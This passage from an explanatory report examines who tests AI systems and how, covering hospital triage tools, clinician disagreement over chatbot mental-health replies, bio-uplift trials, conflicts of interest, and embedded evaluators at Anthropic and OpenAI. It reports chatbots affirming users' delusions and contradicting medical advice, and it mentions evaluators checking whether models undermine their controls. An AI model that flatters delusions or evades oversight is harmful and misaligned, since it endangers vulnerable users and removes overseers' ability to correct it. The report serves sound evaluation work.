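The hospital's wish to go ahead may also bias its testing. By the time anyone tests the system, the hospital may have paid for it and told nurses it will ease their workload. The person running the test may work for the manager who chose the product. On the other hand, the hospital treats the patient whose heart attack the system missed and may have to answer for the error in court, so it has stronger reasons for caution than a company that only sells the software.

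In the 2024 survey, 74% of AI-using hospitals named more than one person or body as accountable for evaluating predictive AI. The most common were a dedicated committee (66%) and the heads of departments (60%). Shared accountability could allow a sceptical committee to hold back an eager department, or it could lead each body to assume that another had done the checking. The survey doesn't show which happens more often.

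### Singapore pairs deployers with testers

One remedy is to pair deployers with outside testers. In February 2025 Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. TechNode Global reports that the deployers came from ten industries, including finance, healthcare, human resources and the public sector.

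The testers examined working products rather than the underlying models. The pilot's brochure, also from the AI Verify Foundation, lists a general health adviser, a tool that summarises medical reports, an assistant for money-laundering investigations, a bank's internal chatbot and an airport's virtual assistant, among others. The foundation puts the total effort at "hundreds of hours", which would average tens of hours for each of the 17 products.

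The organisers note that such products are hard to test because they can fail at more points than a model alone, and because errors are less tolerable in a clinic than in a customer service chatbot. A testing firm therefore can't take a test it built for an airport and use it unchanged in a hospital. It may be able to reuse the software that runs the test, but someone has to decide again what counts as a failure.

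IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. This is easy to believe for a tool that summarises medical reports, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence but leave out the most important finding, and it takes a clinician to notice. The need for experts also limits what pairing deployers with testing firms can achieve. A testing firm can supply engineers and methods, but it will often need the deployer's own clinicians or investigators, who have the least time to spare.

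The organisers published their findings on 29 May 2025, less than four months after the launch. That was enough time to show that pairing is workable, but not whether the tested products later caused less harm than others. Deployers that join such a programme are also likely to care more about testing than most.

The follow-up to the pilot has aimed to help deployers who don't have a testing firm working with them. According to the AI Verify Foundation, IMDA drafted a starter kit of voluntary guidelines for testing applications, the organisers planned to continue the collaboration in another form, such as an "assurance clinic", and the first members of the next group had already signed up. By 2026 the Foundation had added a section of "Sandbox Case Studies" to its website alongside the pilot's cases, so the work appears to have continued.

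At the time of the pilot's report, the starter kit covered four risks: made-up facts, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to attack. Deployers in any industry can use this list, but it omits many domain-specific harms. For example, a triage system that labels a heart attack "routine" hasn't made up a fact, produced undesirable content, disclosed data, or been attacked. A hospital that tested for all four risks would still have to add its own test for missed emergencies.

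### Shared services and vendors' documents

Hospital systems may already be the most common way for hospitals to share testing. A system with twenty hospitals can employ one evaluation team and spread the cost, which probably explains part of the gap between system members and independent hospitals in the federal figures. An independent hospital would need an outside body to provide a shared team. Richwine and colleagues suggest that the Rural Health Transformation Program, a federal scheme, could help rural hospitals build their capacity for AI.

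Others are trying to make outside testing cheaper by standardising it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues argue in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) that standard procedures are especially important because many organisations lack the resources to design their own. In their procedure, an outside assessor interviews everyone involved with the system, from managers to the people it affects, and uses a written scale of good practice to score both how the organisation built the system and the results. The assessor then recommends improvements.

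Kim and colleagues tried their method on a large company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They report finding problems specific to each system. They call the evidence early, and because they applied the method themselves, nobody yet knows how well other assessors would do with it.

Testing firms are also developing standard scales. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes one that rates a product at one of five levels on each of several qualities chosen to suit its use, rather than giving it a pass or fail. Some of the cases behind the scale came from work connected with the Singapore pilot. Resaro sells testing, so it has an interest in the scale's success. A hospital would learn more from a five-level rating than from a pass, but its managers would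 still have to decide which level is good enough for their patients.

Accreditation is another route. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI (HIT Consultant, 2026). Its standards include monitoring and validating how safely the AI performs. Certification is voluntary, so the hospitals that test least have little reason to apply. The programme is also too new for anyone to know whether certified hospitals catch more failures.

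The cheapest way for a supplier to help is to give customers its test results, a description of its training data and a list of uses to avoid, so that each customer doesn't have to find these out alone. The test results may not hold elsewhere, as happened with Epic's first sepsis model. But a hospital that can't run a large test can still check whether the supplier's test patients resembled its own, and use its 300 messages to test the model on the patients who differ. The American Hospital Association asked hospitals in both 2025 and 2026 what share of their AI tools they have this information for, and in 2025 it also asked whether the people who use the tools can see it. A nurse who can see that the supplier tested a triage model only on English messages, for example, has a reason to read the Spanish ones herself.

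## Where domain knowledge is too thin to test well

A hospital with physicians, old messages and a cooperative supplier can usually find out whether a patient's jaw pain was a heart attack, because her records show what happened next. For some other harms, nobody has a reliable answer to test against. Knowledge of a field can fall short in four ways:

- Experts disagree about the right answer, as psychiatrists do about how a chatbot should reply to someone who is suicidal.
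- The harm is too new for anyone to have studied it properly. Delusions that develop over months of talking to a chatbot are an example.
- Nobody knows how a test score relates to harm in the world. A model may answer virology questions well without enabling a beginner to grow a virus.
- Too few experts exist to write the test or check its answers.

### Experts who disagree

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes how more than 170 clinicians helped the company change the way ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies involving serious mental health situations. Clinicians judging the same reply agreed on whether it was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability.

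A raw agreement rate is hard to interpret, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave out the same number of each verdict as they actually did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

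When two clinicians agree on 85% of replies, their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, depends on how often they mark replies as harmful. If each marks half the replies as harmful, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If each marks a tenth, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

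The difference is easier to see in counts. If two clinicians each mark 500 of 1,000 replies as harmful, they have 425 in common. If they each mark 100, they have only 25 in common. In the second case, a developer that fixed only the replies one clinician marked would leave three-quarters of the other's objections unaddressed.

OpenAI published neither a kappa nor the share of replies that its clinicians marked as undesirable. If they marked half, agreement of 71% to 77% would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they marked a fifth, kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. The higher range seems more likely, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations in which bad replies were probably common.

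Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, looked at why such judgements differ. After 90 minutes of practising together and discussing their differences, three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, to messages the researchers had written. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. The results ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and by convention anything below 0.40 is poor.

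In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent reason for their scores. The first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and passed most replies that could not. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, because a safe but cold reply may lead someone to close the chat. A third emphasised cultural context and wanted the chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2 for respecting boundaries. The first psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4 on the same quality. The third gave 163 of those same replies a 2, so averaging the two scores would produce a 3 that reflects neither opinion.

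The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least about those concerning attention-deficit disorder. That gap was only about a seventh of a point on the five-point scale, and three psychiatrists can't represent a profession. But other studies with clinicians have also found limited agreement:

- In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians made 488 ratings of exchanges with simulated users, and the intraclass correlation was 0.31.
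- *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in conversations with teenagers, reports an agreement of 0.55 among three clinicians after two practice sessions. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters. The clinicians differed mainly on when a criterion applied.
- *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) records 229 disagreements between clinicians. In the most common kind, 27.5% of them, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm".

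Psychiatrists disagree about patients too. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the American diagnostic manual DSM-5 in which kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. The clinicians in those trials could examine a person, whereas someone rating a chatbot's reply has only text.

Written standards can raise agreement. Goldfarb and colleagues had experts apply such standards to AI answers about the news and measured agreement at an alpha of 0.69 to 0.83. But experts may agree more easily on the quality of a news source than on the right words for a suicidal person. A written standard can also produce agreement by deciding the disputed question in advance. If the rubric had required every reply to mention that it came from an AI, the three psychiatrists would probably have given matching scores for boundaries, even if they disagreed about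 whether the reminder helps a suicidal person.

A different tester would not remove the disagreement either. The most lenient of the three psychiatrists gave an average score of 4.19 and the strictest gave 3.64, so a developer could improve its result by hiring lenient experts. A university or public body would also have to choose experts, but it would have less reason to prefer lenient ones.

### Harms too new to have been studied

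Some people have lost touch with reality during long periods of chatbot use. Journalists and clinicians call this "AI psychosis", though it is not an established diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, uses the similar term "AI-associated psychosis" for reports of delusions that began or worsened during chatbot use. It concludes that these reports can suggest how a chatbot might contribute, but can't establish that it caused or worsened the illness.

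It can be hard to tell how much harm a chatbot did, even with extracts from the conversation. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Drugs had brought on his mania, and a chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The extracts show what the chatbot wrote, but not whether he would have recovered sooner without it.

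Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the US examined the records of 73 patients whose notes mentioned AI, according to Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026). They concluded that chatbot use had made matters worse for 28 of them, or 0.013% of everyone who had received psychiatric care there. The chatbot reinforced already distorted ideas in 18 of these cases and seemed to set off symptoms in three people who had been healthy. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026), apparently describing the same study, reports that 61% of the cases were first episodes of psychosis.

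The 28 cases are probably an undercount, because a case was counted only if a clinician asked about chatbots and wrote down the answer. But some of these patients might have become ill anyway.

OpenAI estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because people with psychosis use chatbots like everyone else. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional beliefs. The analysis can't show how often chatbots bring on delusions, because it looked at users who were already delusional.

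Emotional dependence is even harder to define. The Russian news article *Исследование* (2026) summarises a paper in JMIR Mental Health by London researchers, which draws on existing studies and cases. The paper links emotional relationships with chatbots to an attachment that resembles addiction. Its lead researcher stresses that the effects vary with people's reasons for using a chatbot, their vulnerability and the support around them. For example, a widower who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening may be neglecting his friends, or he may have no friends left.

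As of late 2026, there is good evidence that chatbots have affirmed delusions and that some patients got worse while using them. Researchers do not yet know how often a chatbot is the cause, how much use it takes or who is most at risk. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) tentatively suggest that a user's existing vulnerability combines with the model's made-up facts and its sycophancy, or tendency to agree with the user.

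Based on that explanation, testers can measure before release whether a model affirms a delusion, keeps affirming it as the conversation goes on, or discourages the user from seeing friends. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, its automated grader scored 97% of an updated GPT-5's replies as meeting OpenAI's own description of good behaviour, up from 50% for the previous version. Testers can also use one AI to play a vulnerable user and another to grade the replies, as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* did. Clinicians rated only 1% of those simulated exchanges as clearly artificial.

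These tests measure what the model writes, not how it affects the reader, because a simulated user can't lose sleep or lose touch with family. In a separate post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI says that recognising risk that only becomes clear over time is a difficult, long-term challenge. It seems reasonable to prefer the model that scores 97% to the one that scores 50%, but nobody has measured how many fewer people become dependent on it.

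A different tester could not fill this gap before release, because the evidence comes from months of use. After release, hospitals and developers could run a joint study if patients agreed to let researchers link their medical records to their chatbot conversations. The study could show what people had been discussing with a chatbot in the weeks before they fell ill. Comparing them with similar people who didn't fall ill could begin to separate cause from coincidence, and the findings could improve the tests for the next model.

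### Scores that nobody can translate into harm

A high score on a virology test doesn't show that anyone could carry out an attack with the model's help. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat a model's capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks. They think benchmark scores are most useful for showing that a capability exists, but are a poor guide to how likely or serious its misuse would be.

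The most direct evidence on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), which reports a randomised trial run by the non-profit Active Site. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

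The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

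Some of the other results favoured the models. In the group with models, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the other group. The group with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

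Written tests had suggested much more help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written and computer-based biology problems and let them use models of roughly the same period for some of the work. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with the models as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28% and virologists without them scored 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The virologists had at most half an hour for each question.

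*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, casts some doubt on one explanation for the gap, that laboratory work depends on hands-on skills. It looked at a step that participants did at a computer, choosing which pieces of DNA to join. The trial had recorded 56 people in the language-model group as requesting the right materials. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and their notebooks showed that only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, four of whom then used the wrong method.

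Twelve people in that group completed the DNA task. That is 21% of 56 but 41% of the 29 who had the right pieces and method, so poor manual skill may have been less of an obstacle than the original figures suggested. Models from 2026 avoid several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and Rodriguez and colleagues think future trials could find a larger effect. SecureBio has an interest here, since it writes the tests whose relevance is in question. But a trial of mid-2025 models doesn't justify reassuring people about a model released in late 2026.

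Even good data on each step are hard to combine into an estimate of risk. If models make each of three steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed and the steps are independent, they make the whole sequence about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues' own estimate for the core sequence was only 1.3, perhaps partly because the same capable people tend to succeed at every step. Jackson and colleagues say most current risk models assume independence, although this is rarely justified.

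The choice of tester matters here if the tester has a laboratory and money for a long trial. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the Active Site trial, so outsiders can run such work with the industry's support. A better-funded tester could recruit more people and repeat the trial with newer models, but it could not make the trial fast. Two new models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work, one only four days before the end. A better-funded tester also couldn't observe the harm itself, because nobody can ethically carry out a biological attack to see whether a model helps.

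Hospitals can more easily check whether a triage system's test score predicts harm. They can run the system under supervision, count how many patients came to harm after it missed their emergencies, and compare that count with the score. The lack of evidence linking test scores to harm is therefore mostly a problem for rare, deliberate attacks.

### Too few experts to check the answers

Benchmarks in specialist fields often contain mistakes because few people can spot them. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) reports errors in 57% of the virology questions checked from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. The errors included wrong answer keys and unclear wording. In 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, reported that published research conflicted with about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it examined in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark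 of expert-written questions. The exam's makers later had experts review questions in chemistry, biology and health, and put the rate of disagreement at about 18%. Zhang and colleagues used this exam as one of their eight tests.

Wrong answer keys distort the highest scores most. If ten questions on a 100-question test have wrong keys, a model that answers everything correctly scores 90, and a model that shares the question writers' mistakes could score higher. In tests for dangerous knowledge, such errors can make the most capable model seem less capable than it is.

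A difficult test is also difficult to audit. When most specialists get a question wrong, the question may be hard or the answer key may be wrong, and only someone who knows that narrow subject can tell. SecureBio had about three dozen leading experts take parts of the Virology Capabilities Test, and few other people could check its answers. Zhang and colleagues say the field is reaching a point where even human experts can no longer reliably evaluate the models.

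Using a different tester, or adding a second one, helps more with this problem than with the others, because people who didn't write the questions are more likely to notice their flaws. Outsiders could find the errors in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public. But publication also spoils a test. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. Questions about dangerous pathogens may be too sensitive to publish at all.

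A public body could maintain a private test and pay specialists from several universities to check its answer key before any developer uses it. One review would serve every developer, so they wouldn't compete for the same few virologists.

### What to do when better testing isn't possible

Testers can start by reporting how far the experts disagreed. Xu, Santosh and Plank argue in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that people who collect human judgements for training models should publish each person's judgement instead of one merged label. They compare this with courts, which issue a single binding ruling but also record the judges' dissents. A report on a chatbot could likewise state that two psychiatrists considered a reply safe and a third objected because it gave no reason to seek help. It should also give the share of replies that each rater marked as harmful, so that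 readers can work out kappa. A clinic whose patients come from many countries might give more weight to the psychiatrist who emphasised culture. Whoever decides whether to release the model would also know which expert opinion they were overruling.

A developer can also limit the release, for example by offering the model only to adults or by restricting detailed answers about pathogens to laboratories it has checked. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons.

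A small trial release won't reveal every rare harm. At the rate recorded at Vanderbilt, 10,000 psychiatric patients would include about one case, and 10,000 ordinary users could easily include none. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the full release, when most alarms would be false because real cases are so rare. If 0.07% of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and almost 10,000 incorrectly. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off between catching cases and raising false alarms, and says that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change its figures considerably. Someone also needs the authority to change the model when the warnings prove real.

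Finally, a developer or deployer can report test results without claiming that the product is safe. A test can support the claim that "the model challenged the delusion in 95 of 100 simulated conversations," but not that "the model doesn't cause delusions." Leaving out the second claim hurts only the product's marketing. For a test of biological knowledge, they could report the score and add that nobody knows how much that knowledge would help an attacker.

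### Thin knowledge as an excuse

People can use uncertainty to justify either releasing a model or blocking it. A developer in a hurry could release a model that agrees with everything its users say, on the grounds that nobody has shown that chatbots cause psychosis. An opponent of the release could demand proof that the model won't cause psychosis, which no test could provide.

One reply to the developer is that a lack of proof isn't evidence of safety. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between their groups, but their result is compatible with models more than doubling a novice's chance of success. Professional bodies also don't always wait for proof of cause. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) describes psychologists pushing for safeguards to protect vulnerable users.

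Delaying a model's release can also harm people. Jafari and colleagues note that people wait an estimated average of 11 years between the first symptoms of a mental illness and the start of treatment, and that chatbots can reach those who can't get or afford care. They add that someone in crisis may feel dismissed by a chatbot that refuses to engage. A tester who counts only harmful replies would miss this harm.

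How much caution makes sense depends largely on whether anyone could notice the harm in time and undo it. If a chatbot proves too agreeable, its developer can change it within weeks, although that comes too late for the people it has already hurt. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut undesirable replies by 65% to 80% across several areas of mental health. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, an update can't undo that, and it won't reach copies of the model that people have already downloaded. It is therefore consistent to release a chatbot with monitoring despite doubts about whether users will come to depend on it, but to hold back detailed help with pathogens despite equally serious doubts about whether that help makes a difference.

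Before testing begins, the developer could write down which results would stop the release, which would limit it, and when it will revisit the decision. A delay would then have an end date and a release would have conditions, making it harder for either side to use uncertainty as an excuse.

Testers can already check for some harmful behavior, even where the science is unsettled. Psychiatrists may argue for years about whether chatbots cause psychosis, but few would defend a chatbot that tells a man in a manic episode to ignore his doctors.

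## Independence: who pays, who chooses and who publishes

A tester may find that a chatbot tells manic patients to ignore their doctors. If the company that wants to launch the chatbot chose the tester, pays for the test and can edit the report, the public may get a milder version of the finding or none at all. A test can fall well short of independence even if nobody lies. A tester is independent when it can choose its methods, reach its own conclusions and publish them without undue influence from the organisation whose model it is testing.

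### How an interest bends a test

Suppose a company wants to show that its model is safe. It can make the model look better than it is in several ways, and each would be easy to defend in a meeting:

- It chooses convenient harms. It might test whether the model invents drug names, which it rarely does, and leave missed heart attacks for a later study.
- It puts little effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A tester who asks each virology question once, in plain words, will report a weaker model than a determined attacker would find.
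- It scores leniently. When a patient has a heart attack and the model advises seeing a doctor "soon", the marking guide might count that as a correct answer.
- It publishes selectively. If a model misses 10% of emergencies and the company tests it on five samples of 100 emergencies each, the best of the five will typically show only six or seven misses, purely by chance.

Limited testing time has the same effect on a model's score whether or not anyone intended it. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 before its release in 2025 and expected that more elicitation would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

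A third party that the developer chooses and pays faces most of these pressures. The contract names the harms to test for, and the developer decides how many days the tester gets, which limits how thoroughly the tester can draw out the model's capabilities. The tester also has a reason to score borderline answers in the developer's favor, because the developer awards the next contract. The developer may also control publication. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a contract that the news agency saw can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

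Testers who want to be invited back also have a reason to avoid offending the developer. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan described what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

A deployer in a hurry can also bias a test. At a hospital group that has already paid for a triage system, the manager who promised a launch by spring may not treat patients. The group might test the system on clearly written daytime messages, count "routine, but call if it gets worse" as a caught emergency, and keep the results in a committee's files.

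### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on what happens when a company stops choosing and paying its own auditor comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Industrial plants there had to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

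The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for readings that agreed with the repeat measurements.

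Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in their exhaust. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as a legal one. The difference also held among audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time, so they seem to have reported more honestly when the plant was not their customer.

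The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on a combined index, and the plants that had polluted most made most of the cuts. Because the four changes were introduced more or less together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment alone would have achieved.

### Industry-funded drug studies

Some of the Gujarat auditors probably made up their readings. Drug research offers evidence on subtler influence. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled research that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with those with other funding.

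Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded studies to report that a product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies reported that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 company-funded ones would. The data on side effects were too sparse to show a difference (ratio 1.37, interval 0.64 to 2.93).

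The company-funded studies did about as well as the others on most of the usual quality checks, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. So the slant probably came from choices those checks don't cover, such as comparing the drug with a weak rival or not publishing a disappointing trial. The company-funded studies' written conclusions also matched their results less often. Part of the gap could be innocent, since companies have good reason to fund large trials of drugs that already look promising.

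### What carries over to AI

A hospital can't rule out bias in a developer's test report by checking the method. The developer could recruit hundreds of physicians, hide from them which model wrote each answer, and still choose the topics on which its model does best. Drug researchers usually have to register a trial before it starts, which makes the trial harder to hide. AI testers rarely register their tests, so selective publication may be easier for them.

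The Gujarat remedy is harder to copy in AI testing. A technician can go back to a chimney and measure it again, but a second tester can rerun the same 300 patient messages only if the developer keeps that version of the model available. When the score depends on psychiatrists' opinions, a second team may disagree without either team having a conflict of interest. Random assignment also requires many interchangeable auditors. Plenty of people could check whether a drafting tool invents court cases, but only a few organisations can test whether a model helps with a pathogen. Finally, the plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because a regulator with the power to punish them read the reports.

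The repeat measurements look easiest to borrow. If a second team reran a random tenth of every tester's cases and could publish any discrepancy, a lenient tester would run some risk of embarrassment, even if the developer still paid for the testing.

### Products that both makers and outsiders tested

Legal research tools are a rare case in which the makers' claims and an outside measurement are both public. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations for its tool, Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to several such products and found error rates of 17% to 33%, with Lexis+ AI at the lower end and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, at the upper end.

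The two sides had counted different things. LexisNexis claimed that its linked citations lead to real documents. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a real source that didn't support it, so a tool whose links all work could still hallucinate by their definition. Thomson Reuters replied that its own testing had found about 90% accuracy on questions like those its customers ask. The researchers had deliberately included some questions with a false premise, which customers may ask less often. Without the company's questions and marking scheme, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap that explains.

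Thomson Reuters had also declined at first to give the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, so they tested another of its products. It provided access after they published their first results. A maker can therefore influence what researchers test by withholding access, even if it can't choose the researchers.

OpenAI's disagreement with the Icahn team about ChatGPT Health is similar. OpenAI said that it welcomed independent research, but that the study didn't reflect how people normally use the product and that it keeps updating the model. The objection about normal use has some force, because the test had the model answer with one of four letters. OpenAI's own HealthBench uses realistic conversations, but a model could earn most of its points with clear, careful explanations and still advise too few people to go to hospital.

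Neither result shows whether the chatbot would tell patients to go to hospital in time after an ordinary conversation, which is what they most need to know. To measure this, a tester could play the patient and answer the chatbot's questions, and physicians could score only its final advice on urgency. If OpenAI and the outside team agreed on the format and marking scheme beforehand, neither could blame the test design afterwards.

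### Embedded evaluators and their money

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators, and the argument over who would pay began almost immediately. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work.

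*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture itself, although Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also have a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). If Faculty reports a serious fault in Claude, the finding could hurt a business that its parent company, Accenture, shares with Anthropic.

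A handful of groups, mostly non-profits, do this work, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators still need a viable business model. An average of $200 million a year from each of two companies would fund a lot of evaluation in a field where METR and Apollo Research have each assigned a team of six to a major developer.

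METR doesn't charge developers for its evaluations, and Transluce isn't taking payment for its work at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, appears to have a more commercial relationship with OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks a lot like contract work.

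### The arrangements so far

By late November 2026 several evaluators had published or agreed terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz describe those at OpenAI.

| Evaluator | Work and access | Publication |
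|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk staff, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, checking whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
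| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, with a handful of models | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyses the internals of models in training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

OpenAI also plans for METR to look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

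OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can also take a dispute to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company. The committee will receive the unredacted report, including the parts about internal-only models that the public won't see.

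### Who controls publication

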